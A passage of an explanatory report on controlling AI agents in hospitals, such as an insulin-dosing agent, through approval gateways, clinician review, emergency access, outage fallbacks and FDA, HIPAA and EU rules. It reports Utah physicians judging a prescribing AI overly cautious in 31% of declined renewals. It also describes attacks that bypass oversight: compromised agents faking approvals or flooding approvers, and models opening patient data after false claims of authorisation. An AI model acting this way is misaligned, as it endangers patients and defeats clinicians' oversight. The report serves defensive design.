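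Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway with most of these features, described in *Approve What, Exactly?*. They argue that an approval gives protection only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that then takes place. The second condition comes from European payment rules, under which a payer's code is valid only for the amount and recipient that the payer was shown. Asking for a "yes" in the agent's own chat meets neither condition. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, one agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the stranger who had requested the reset.

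Kodathala and colleagues audited ten programs for running agents. They were able to test whether an action could change after approval in eight of them, and in four it could. None of the ten appeared to produce a record of approval that an outsider could verify. *EP Authorization Receipts*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026, proposes a portable record of this kind, based on a signature over the exact action.

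An approval should work only once, even if the action fails. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a failed call uses up its permit, so a retry needs a new one. This could annoy a nurse whose approved change never reached the pump, but the gateway often can't distinguish a command that failed from one that worked but whose confirmation was lost.

Doctors in the United States already approve some prescriptions this way. The federal rule on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids, is in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations. It requires the software to show the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions, and the doctor to sign with two-factor authentication while these details are still on the screen. Any change to these details before signing requires a new review, and any change to the prescription's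 required contents after signing cancels the prescription. An assistant may enter the data, but only the prescriber may sign.

### A physical act as proof of intent

An attacker who controls a nurse's computer can click "approve" but can't press a button on a pump in another building. Hospitals that send infusion orders to pumps electronically usually rely on a nurse pressing that button. The nurse scans the patient's wristband, the drug and the pump, checks the rate on the pump's screen, and presses start.

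A pump could treat an agent's request the same way. It would verify the command's tag, display "insulin, 3.0 to 3.5" and wait for the nurse to press the button. The pump must take the displayed values from the command it is about to carry out. If the nurse read the rate on a computer and pressed an unmarked button on the pump, an attacker could show 3.5 on the computer and send 8.0 to the pump.

When nobody is at the bedside, a separate device can provide weaker proof. The eCFR rule accepts a hard token, a small device separate from the computer, as one of the prescriber's two authentication factors. Kodathala and colleagues use a passkey, a private key that the phone uses only after its owner unlocks it. The passkey signs the hash without showing what it represents, so the nurse still relies on the page that shows the card. In their experiments, a second device had no measurable benefit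 over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine. It should help more if an attacker fully controls that machine.

A button press proves that somebody was there, but not that they read the screen. Requiring one also takes a nurse away from other patients, so it suits starting an infusion or doubling a rate better than every small adjustment.

### What the approver sees

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the content of an approval request affects people's decisions. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them into four groups, each shown a different approval screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent doing office work, six of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has asked the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks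 to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the approver knows the file contains the raw invoices.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the call as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
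| The values, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the last screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the one before it, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The participants were unpaid volunteers judging invented office tasks, so nurses might do better or worse.

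For the insulin agent, a card showing only "Set pump 4 to 3.5?" would be close to the weakest approval screen. A better one would also show the physician's instruction, the last few blood sugar readings, the total rise over the past two hours, and the fact that another agent paused the tube feed 20 minutes ago. That last item could let the nurse catch the dangerous combination that a gateway misses when it checks each agent separately.

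The agent shouldn't write the card that the approver reads. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description of each action, and 98% when they read a card that the gateway had built from the call. With the gateway's card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The experiment included no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often a nurse would catch an attack.

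### Whether clinicians catch mistakes

Hospitals have years of experience with warnings that ask a clinician to reconsider. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, a new system gave an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

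Many warnings are wrong, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians ignore good ones. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrower alert, for patients whose genes make them process certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient hadn't. That difference looks more like judgement than habit, although earlier use doesn't guarantee that the drug is safe. Frequent false alarms can still turn overriding into a reflex, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* says that clinicians can then miss the alerts that matter.

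Unlike an alert, which warns the clinician that something may be wrong, an agent's approval request implies that the proposed action is right. Such requests invite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the best-known measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic, but they suggest that expertise gives only partial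 protection against wrong suggestions.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did may be larger.

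*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a way to reduce the bias. In it, 72 physicians judged similar cases, again with errors in half the advice. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the advice, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. A hospital could put a similar rating on an approval card, but if all the models made the same mistake, a green light would make it harder to catch.

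There is less evidence about clinicians approving an AI system's actions in advance. In the closest study, by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, as physicians at BJC and WashU do. On average, they missed two thirds of the drafts with errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an agent with a similar model that didn't work as an agent, and reports over-reliance rates of 23.9% and 27.4%. It inferred trust from how physicians ranked the systems' answers, so it didn't test whether physicians would have stopped a wrong action.

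In Utah's prescription pilot, which involved real patients, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare. When the AI declined to renew, they considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. The 91% is hard to interpret, because physicians would agree with the AI both if it was right and if they had stopped checking carefully. A hospital could test how carefully its staff check by having the gateway occasionally show a nurse a deliberately wrong request, much as airports insert fake dangerous items into baggage scans. The gateway would record the nurse's answer and never send the command.

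### Approving every action or only the risky ones

If the insulin agent adjusts the rate every ten minutes, it makes 72 requests in 12 hours. The median time for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study was 33 seconds per request. At that rate, approving all 72 would take about 40 minutes per patient, and a nurse with four such patients would spend more than two and a half hours of the shift on approvals. If only six requests per patient needed approval, approvals for all four patients would take about 13 minutes.

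Human approval takes attention as well as time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a budget, and contrasts a guard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. A reviewer who receives 500 is likely to start approving them without reading. Programmers who use AI agents often stop reviewing actions before they run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports involving agents and file systems, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do.

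Hospital data also support interrupting people rarely and firmly. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes hospital software that sorts doubtful prescriptions into three levels. It intercepted 96.91% of the 3,427 prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54.2% of the 68,341 that got a warning, and 0.99% of the 52,146 that got a reminder. Doctors presumably had little choice at the mandatory level, so the higher rate there doesn't show that they judged those cases better. But the 0.99% rate suggests that the reminders achieved very little.

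The argument for requiring approval for every action is that otherwise someone has to decide which actions are risky, and a harmful action misjudged as safe gets no human check. People don't agree well on which actions are risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because small increases can add up, the approval rule should also cover totals. The nurse might have to approve any rate above 3.0 and any rise of more than 1 unit per hour within two hours, however many steps the agent took.

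A compromised agent could keep sending approval requests until the nurse gives in. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway limits the number of requests, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of their tests with a simulated human approver. After two or three refusals in a row, the gateway should probably stop accepting requests from the agent and ask the nurse to take over the infusion.

Some systems replace approval with later checks on a sample. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of renewals in the Utah pilot's second phase, which is much lighter than the review of the next 1,000 requests described earlier. If 10 renewals in 1,000 were wrong, a random 10% sample would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all of them. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objects that such plans make human review "episodic rather than continuous". About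 three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal then. Sampling can reveal a common fault in time to correct it but can't stop a single wrong dose, so it is better suited to reversible paperwork than to insulin dosing.

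### Emergency access to records and implants

Unlike human approval, which adds a restriction, emergency access removes one. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in the emergency department, and the doctor on duty isn't on the list of people who may open the patient's record. Most electronic record systems have an override for this, which hospitals call "break the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. The doctor enters a reason, and the system opens that one patient's record without waiting for approval. A careful design closes the record again after perhaps an hour, unless the doctor extends the access. It also logs everything the doctor opened and alerts a privacy officer, who later checks whether the doctor was on duty and treating the patient.

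The override is acceptable because its use is reviewed later, but that review breaks down if staff use the override all the time. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of all users, had used self-authorised access to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Emergencies can't explain use on this scale. The ordinary permissions were probably too narrow for everyday work, and no privacy officer could examine so many cases by hand. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how many of the accesses were unjustified.

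Other hospital data show that some staff look at records without a good reason. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports that the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018, all of them medical staff who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they weren't treating. These accesses weren't necessarily emergency overrides, and the rate of misuse can't be calculated without the total number of accesses. The system emailed some of the employees the same night, so a hospital doesn't have to wait for a yearly audit to detect such access.

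Implants need emergency access too, and cardiologists have long used a magnet for this. Holding it over the implant makes most pacemakers pace at a fixed rate and stops most implanted defibrillators from delivering shocks. The effect usually ends when the doctor removes the magnet. This method needs no password or network. Anyone close enough to touch the patient could misuse it, but an attacker using a radio from a distance could not.

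A magnet can't change all of an implant's settings. To allow full changes, an implant could accept a new programming device once the device has touched the patient's skin, allow changes for half an hour, and store the device's identity and every change in the implant's memory. The patient's usual clinic could then review this record at the next visit.

### Whether an agent should be able to override a restriction

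The argument for letting agents use emergency access is that an emergency may leave too little time to wait for approval. An agent that monitors patients at night may be the first to detect a severe reaction, and it might need to check the allergy list at once. The patient could die while the agent finds a doctor to open the record. An agent also wouldn't open a neighbour's record out of curiosity, and it can log its full reason each time it uses emergency access.

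Most designers of access controls find the arguments against letting agents use the override stronger, and with good reason. The override depends on a claim that there is an emergency, and anyone who can put text in a referral letter can make that claim. In Lee and colleagues' study, three of the models opened identifying data far more often after being told falsely that someone had approved it. The fear of discipline that deters staff from misusing the override doesn't deter a program. An agent could also open every record on the ward in seconds, before a privacy officer reads the first alert.

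A narrow emergency rule can give a hospital most of the benefit of a general override. The physician can write the rule in advance and make it depend on a measurement, not on the agent's description of the situation. For example, if a bedside glucose reading falls below 4 mmol/L, the gateway could let the agent stop the insulin immediately, regardless of the limit on step size, while an alarm calls a nurse. This would also fix the fault in the earlier insulin policy, which allowed the rate to fall by only 1 unit per hour at a time. If the sensor is wrong, the patient goes without insulin for a few minutes until the nurse arrives, which is much less dangerous than continuing insulin during real hypoglycaemia.

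Access to patient records can work similarly. The agent could have standing permission to read the allergy list of any patient it monitors, and ask a clinician to use break-glass emergency access for anything else. When a clinician does so, the agent's access should cover the same patient and end at the same time as the clinician's.

### When a security control stops care

A control that fails closed refuses every action once it stops working. This is usually right for records queries. If the gateway is down and the insulin agent can't read a nutrition note, the agent waits, and a nurse can read the note through their own login. Opening all records to every program during an outage would avoid a temporary delay but permanently expose patients' private information. The exception is information needed immediately, such as a patient's allergies before an injection, so hospitals need a read-only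 copy of essential facts that staff can reach without the main system.

A security control can cause harm if it blocks equipment that is treating a patient. In 2016 the manufacturer Merge Healthcare reported to the FDA that one of its monitoring computers had gone blank during a heart catheterisation because antivirus software was scanning its files. Staff took about five minutes to restart it while the patient lay sedated, then completed the procedure.

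A much larger failure followed in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues used internet scans to look for effects on 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruption at 759 of them, or 34% (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). Of the 1,098 affected services they identified, 239 were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring, medical images and the portals where staff read records. Most services recovered within six hours, but some outages lasted more than two days, partly because technicians had to repair each computer by hand. The scans couldn't show whether staff found workarounds or whether any patients were harmed.

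Expired certificates cause less noticeable failures. In the summer of 2020, California failed to renew one, and for several days its disease-reporting system couldn't receive Covid-19 test results from Quest Diagnostics, a large laboratory company. Door locks can also fail. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review from September 2026, found social media posts in which staff reported that broken door-access and paging systems had prevented life-saving care. These posts are weak evidence for any single case, but the failure they describe is plausible.

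A device can stop working because one of its own checks is wrong. According to recall data copied by Beudamed, a software fault in the Tandem Mobi insulin pump could make it falsely detect a failure in its vibration motor and stop delivering insulin. The motor only produces alerts that the wearer can feel. The FDA told users who got the resulting alarm to switch to their backup method of insulin delivery and check their blood sugar regularly. An earlier fault in a phone app for another Tandem pump drained the pump's battery, which could also stop the insulin. Healthcare Purchasing News' *iOS App Meant to Work in Conjunction with t:slim Insulin Pump Recalled* cites 224 reported injuries, none of them fatal.

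Under the rule on controlled-drug prescriptions, if a doctor signs with a personal key and the software sends the prescription without that signature, the software must first check the doctor's certificate and must not send the prescription if the certificate is invalid. If transmission fails for a technical reason, the software may print the prescription instead, with a note of the intended pharmacy and the time of the failed attempt. The patient can then still get the drug, and the pharmacist can use the note to check that nobody has already dispensed it.

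### An outage during the insulin infusion

Suppose the gateway stops working at 4:00, while the pump is delivering 3.0 units per hour, and the agent can no longer change the rate. The outage lasts five hours, about the median that Tully and colleagues measured for hospital groups whose record connections failed. The table compares four responses, first for a patient whose needs stay the same and then for one whose tube feed stops at 4:30.

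| Response | Insulin over five hours | Needs stay the same | Tube feed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the infusion | None | Blood sugar climbs; a patient with type 1 diabetes may become seriously ill | Low blood sugar is less likely, but a patient with type 1 diabetes still needs some insulin |
| Hold the last rate, 3.0 | 15 units | Blood sugar probably stays near the target | Blood sugar may fall dangerously low |
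| Return to a preset rate, 1.0 | 5 units | Blood sugar rises, but more slowly than with no insulin | Low blood sugar is less likely than at 3.0, but still possible |
| Hand control to a nurse | Depends on the readings | The nurse tests blood sugar and keeps or adjusts the rate | The nurse lowers the rate and gives glucose if necessary |

If the pump can't reach the gateway, failing closed should mean refusing new commands from the agent while continuing the infusion, which gives the hospital time to respond. Stopping the motor would turn a network fault into a medical emergency. Likewise, when a token or the physician's 12-hour permission expires, the agent should lose the power to change the rate, but the infusion should continue.

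The nurse is the best of the four options but can't arrive instantly, so a hospital would have to combine the four. The gateway could send the pump a signed signal every minute. After three missing signals, at 4:03, the pump would sound an alarm and hold the rate at 3.0. The nurse would test the patient's blood sugar and set the rate by hand. If nobody had responded by 4:20, the pump would sound a louder alarm and drop to 1.0, a fallback rate the physician chose for this patient when the infusion started. These times are only illustrative. A physician might choose a different fallback for a patient with type 1 diabetes than for one who still produces some insulin.

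Handover to a nurse fails if it depends on the system that has failed. A nurse who has to log in to the pump through the hospital's identity server can't take over when that server is down. The pump's keypad has to work without the network, and the ward needs a blood glucose meter that does too. Staffing may be the harder problem, because an outage that affects one pump probably affects all of them. With 20 agent-controlled infusions on a ward and four nurses, each nurse would suddenly have to test five patients and adjust their pumps, possibly while the record system is also down.

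An attacker can trigger the fallback by blocking the network, so the fallback must not loosen any other check. If a pump accepted unsigned commands during an outage, the attacker could forge or replay commands, which the tags and counters are supposed to prevent. The pump should keep its dose limits in every mode and, during an outage, accept changes only from the person at its keypad.

When the system recovers from an outage, the agent may act on outdated information. By 9:00 the nurse has lowered the rate to 1.5, but the agent may still have 3.0 in its working notes and a request for 3.5 waiting for approval. The gateway should cancel everything from before the outage, read the actual rate from the pump, and leave the nurse in control until the nurse hands the infusion back to the agent.

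## What medical device and health data regulators require

The law explicitly requires few of the controls described so far. Binding rules for medical devices and health data mostly set broad goals, such as protecting a device against unauthorised access. Specific advice on replay attacks, least privilege and safe ranges comes mainly from guidance, and a company may depart from that guidance if it meets the legal goal another way. Technical standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

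Most of these rules also predate AI agents. How they apply to the insulin agent depends on who makes the pump, who supplies the agent and who runs it.

### Section 524B: the US law on connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main binding US law on medical device cybersecurity. Congress passed it in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning a device that can connect to the internet, has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats, and contains software that the maker validated, installed or authorised.

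The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets "can connect" broadly. In its guidance of 3 February 2026, FDA counts any device with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a cloud connection or even just a USB or serial port, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to be connected. A pump that takes its rate from a pump server clearly qualifies.

Anyone who applies to market a cyber device must do three things:

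1. Submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
2. Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. The maker has to offer patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify, and for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.
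3. Provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

FDA interprets "related systems" to include the maker's update servers and the device's connections to hospital networks. The pump's maker therefore has to consider what might reach the pump over the hospital's network, which could include an AI agent.

The duties begin with an application to FDA, so a pump that has been on sale since 2015 isn't covered until its maker applies to change it. Adding connectivity or changing the encryption algorithm may require such an application. A maker that added an interface for AI agents to an old pump could therefore bring the pump under section 524B. FDA accepts much less paperwork for a change that is unlikely to affect security, such as a new material. The maker can refer to its earlier plan, but it still has to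 provide the list of components and should report any critical vulnerabilities.

### The controls FDA recommends

Section 524B doesn't specify encryption, access rights or any other particular control. Appendix 1 of the February guidance does, but only as recommendations. FDA says that "should" in its guidance means something is suggested, not required.

FDA's advice on commands matches most of the pump's checks in the insulin example. The device itself should authenticate commands with strong cryptography, and potentially harmful commands should be protected against replay, for example with a number that is never used twice. FDA warns that an ordinary checksum is not a security control, and it considers keeping the message format secret an inherently weak protection.

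Cryptography depends on keys staying secret, so FDA recommends an additional physical signal of intent, such as pressing a switch, for operations where an unauthenticated command could cause harm. Requiring this signal for an agent's frequent small adjustments is impractical, so the maker of a pump designed for agents to control would probably have to justify a different safeguard.

FDA recommends least privilege for users and system functions, among others. Its definition of authorisation includes permissions that a system grants to software, so it already covers agents. In one of FDA's examples, an attacker with a patient's credential should not be able to change medication doses. By the same reasoning, an agent's credential for setting a rate shouldn't let it use maintenance functions or switch off the dose limits. Devices should also deny by default and reject connections that nobody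 has expressly permitted.

The cryptography should follow current NIST standards or be equally strong, and makers should expect it to remain strong for the device's whole service life, which is hard to predict for a pump that may run until 2040. FDA also advises makers to ensure that breaking into one device can't reveal the keys of others. It recommends against storing master keys on devices and against generating keys from serial numbers, which patients or recall notices may disclose. A maker that computes each pump's key from a master key and a serial number, as in the scheme described earlier, should expect questions even if the master key never leaves its hardware module.

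FDA points out that cryptographic checks don't show whether data is valid, so devices should, where appropriate, also check that incoming values are within safe limits. Such a check would stop the request for 25 units per hour. But Appendix 1 doesn't recommend calculating the limits from the patient's latest readings.

Devices should record security events such as logins, configuration changes and unusual traffic, and store the logs off the device so that investigators can use them. Appendix 1 doesn't mention hash chains or recording which physician authorised an agent's command. It recommends that makers specify how well a device can work without a network connection for a long time, which matters when the gateway fails during an infusion.

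In the main text of its guidance, FDA recommends that makers describe how their devices would resist an attack that could harm several patients at once. FDA recognises that an attacker could take over software that isn't itself a medical device and use it to affect one. An attacker could use an AI agent with access to every pump on a ward in this way.

### How FDA can refuse a device

A maker that ignores the recommendations may still fail to get its device onto the market. When Congress passed section 524B, it kept FDA's power to demand reasonable assurance that devices are safe and effective, and FDA interprets that assurance as including cybersecurity.

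Most devices that need FDA's permission get it through a 510(k) application, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. FDA may ask the maker for more performance data, and if the data is inadequate, it would likely find the software not substantially equivalent. The maker would therefore need encryption in practice, even though no rule requires it for alarm software.

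FDA's quality regulation is also binding. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality management standard that requires device makers to verify and validate their designs. If a pump maker lists "reject replayed commands" as a design requirement, it must verify that the finished pump meets it.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

None of this was written with language models in mind. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page introducing the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and is not meant to change policy. The page also leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches the paper discusses.

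*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) assesses risk by what the software does and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. It divides what the software does into four levels, which the table applies to insulin.

| Level of activity | What an insulin agent would do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Show the trend in blood sugar |
| Action-directing information | Tell the nurse to raise the rate to 2.5 |
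| Action under clinical supervision | Set the rate to 2.5 once a nurse approves |
| Fully autonomous action | Set the rate to 2.5 by itself |

Information alone can rank as high risk. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper's low-risk examples include hydrocortisone for poison ivy, while advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high even though a person carries it out. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. An agent that changes an intravenous insulin rate without approval would presumably rank near the top on both axes.

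An output's effect matters more than its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction any less directive. A conversation can also drift from general information towards instructions, so FDA asks how to assess the whole exchange.

FDA treats agents as a separate topic. Some uses, such as documentation or care coordination, may fall outside its authority over devices, but others, such as controlling another medical device, could fall within it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA asks whether autonomous multi-step action, use of external tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for extra evaluation or oversight.

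FDA's most concrete ideas are in its proposed tests. According to Innolitics' summary, FDA suggests ten areas for benchmarking. One area, "agentic competencies", covers whether an agent plans within safe bounds, recognises errors from its tools, and stops at human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Others include resistance to prompt injection, and calculations such as doses based on weight or kidney function. Makers would test the finished device as hospitals will use it, not just the underlying model. This would favour makers who build in a gateway and dose limits, because those controls would be part of the device tested.

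Some form of clinical confirmation would follow the benchmarks. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases but its outputs don't affect care. The hospital could record the rates the insulin agent would have set and compare them with the nurses' decisions. The comparison couldn't show how the agent's rates would have affected a patient's blood sugar, so it would be more useful for finding gross errors than for proving a benefit.

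Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA's paper doesn't connect positions on the grid to the existing device classes or specify how much evidence each position requires. Formal policy could take months or years. After FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, it approved the first plans for pre-agreed changes to such devices years before it had guidance on those plans. Individual decisions, such as the clearance of the insulin app UpDoc, may therefore shape practice before any general policy does. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, although Innolitics counts UpDoc as one that does.

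### What the comments argue about

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports using the grid's two axes to think about risk but objects to making them a new classification system. It worries that a small difference in how a maker describes a device could greatly change the maker's obligations, and that makers would then design around the boundaries. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

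The Chamber also wants the assessment to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. If a nurse's approval lowers a device's official risk, the nurse may also get the blame when a mistake gets through. Groups representing healthcare providers seem to see this danger. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The experiments on automation bias suggest that FDA should let human review lower a device's official risk only to a limited extent unless the maker has tested how many errors reviewers catch.

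FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which is another point of disagreement. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version on one population. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade seems reasonable for software that drafts notes, but with an agent that sets insulin rates, monitoring would detect some faults only after they had harmed a patient.

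Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how makers should write the design requirements that their test criteria are based on. A maker can't set a pass mark for "safe insulin control" until it has decided which patients, rates and failures the agent must handle.

### HIPAA: access, audit and encryption

US device law covers safety and effectiveness, and FDA generally doesn't regard the loss of confidential health information as a direct safety problem. A separate law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers that information. Its Security Rule binds health insurers, hospitals and most other healthcare providers, and the "business associates" that handle patient data for them. An agent supplier that receives patient records from a hospital would normally be a business associate and need a contract setting out its duties.

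The Security Rule divides its detailed provisions into "required" and "addressable". The hospital must assess whether an addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances, and adopt it if so. Otherwise, the hospital must document why not and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable.

| Subject | What the Security Rule says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only people and software programs with access rights may reach electronic patient data | Required |
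| Identity | Each user has a unique name or number, and the system verifies who is seeking access | Required |
| Audit | Systems record activity, and the hospital examines the records | Required |
| Emergency access | Procedures exist for obtaining necessary patient data in an emergency | Required |
| Automatic logoff | Sessions end after a period of inactivity | Addressable |
| Encryption | Systems encrypt stored data and data in transit | Addressable |

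The access provision names software programs, so a hospital can't argue that its duty to limit access covers only staff. An agent that works through a nurse's login would undermine the identity and audit provisions, because its actions would be recorded as the nurse's.

The emergency provision applies to patient data, not to control of a pump. The required procedure could be a "break the glass" override or a read-only copy of essential records for use during an outage. The rule doesn't specify whether an AI agent may use the override.

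In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to remove the distinction between required and addressable measures, with few exceptions. Encryption would become mandatory for stored data and data in transit, except on some medical devices. The proposal would also require multi-factor authentication, vulnerability scans every six months and a yearly penetration test. The department estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, and hospital groups objected. Its regulatory agenda gave May 2026 as the target for a final rule, but agencies often miss such targets. A hospital should therefore check the Federal Register for a final version before treating encryption as addressable. Hospitals already have a reason to encrypt, because losing properly encrypted records generally doesn't trigger HIPAA's duty to notify patients of a breach.

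### The "minimum necessary" rule

HIPAA's Privacy Rule separately limits the use, disclosure and request of patient data to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Lee and colleagues modelled the strictest instructions in their experiment on this standard.

The rule doesn't apply when a hospital discloses records to another healthcare provider for treatment, or when a provider requests them for that purpose. This exception doesn't cover a hospital's use of its own records. For internal use, the hospital must identify which members of its workforce need access, to which categories of data and under what conditions. Its policy may allow access to the whole record where that is justified.

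An agent isn't a member of the workforce, so it is unclear how a hospital should apply this provision. The natural approach is to write a policy for the agent as if it were a job role. The insulin agent's policy would list only the facts it needs to set a rate. If the agent were given the physician's access instead, it could read almost everything.

### The EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding in every member state and applies to software with a medical purpose as well as hardware. Under the safety requirements in Annex I, makers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security. They must specify the minimum security measures needed to run the software, including protection against unauthorised access. They must also protect devices with electronics, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could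 stop them from working as intended.

The regulation is stricter than US device law about doses, at least on paper. A device that delivers a substance to a patient must control the amount accurately enough to be safe and have a way to prevent or indicate a dangerous amount. It must also prevent the accidental release of dangerous levels as far as possible. These requirements apply to the pump whatever sends the command. If a pump ran at 25 units per hour without warning, its maker couldn't defend it just by showing that the command had a valid signature.

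MDCG 2019-16, non-binding guidance from a group of national authorities, gives the details. It lists security capabilities for makers to consider, including authorisation, audit records, encryption of stored and transmitted data, and emergency access. Under the guidance, the maker, the company that installs the system and the hospital should share responsibility for security.

The regulation also sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. Treatment devices that measure the patient and largely determine the treatment themselves, such as closed-loop systems, are in class III, the highest. A pump and an insulin agent sold together as a system that adjusts the insulin rate from blood sugar readings would probably be in class III. The maker would need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before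 sale.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers patient data. It requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to use encryption where appropriate. Unlike HIPAA, it has no exception to the data limit for sharing between treating providers.

### The EU AI Act

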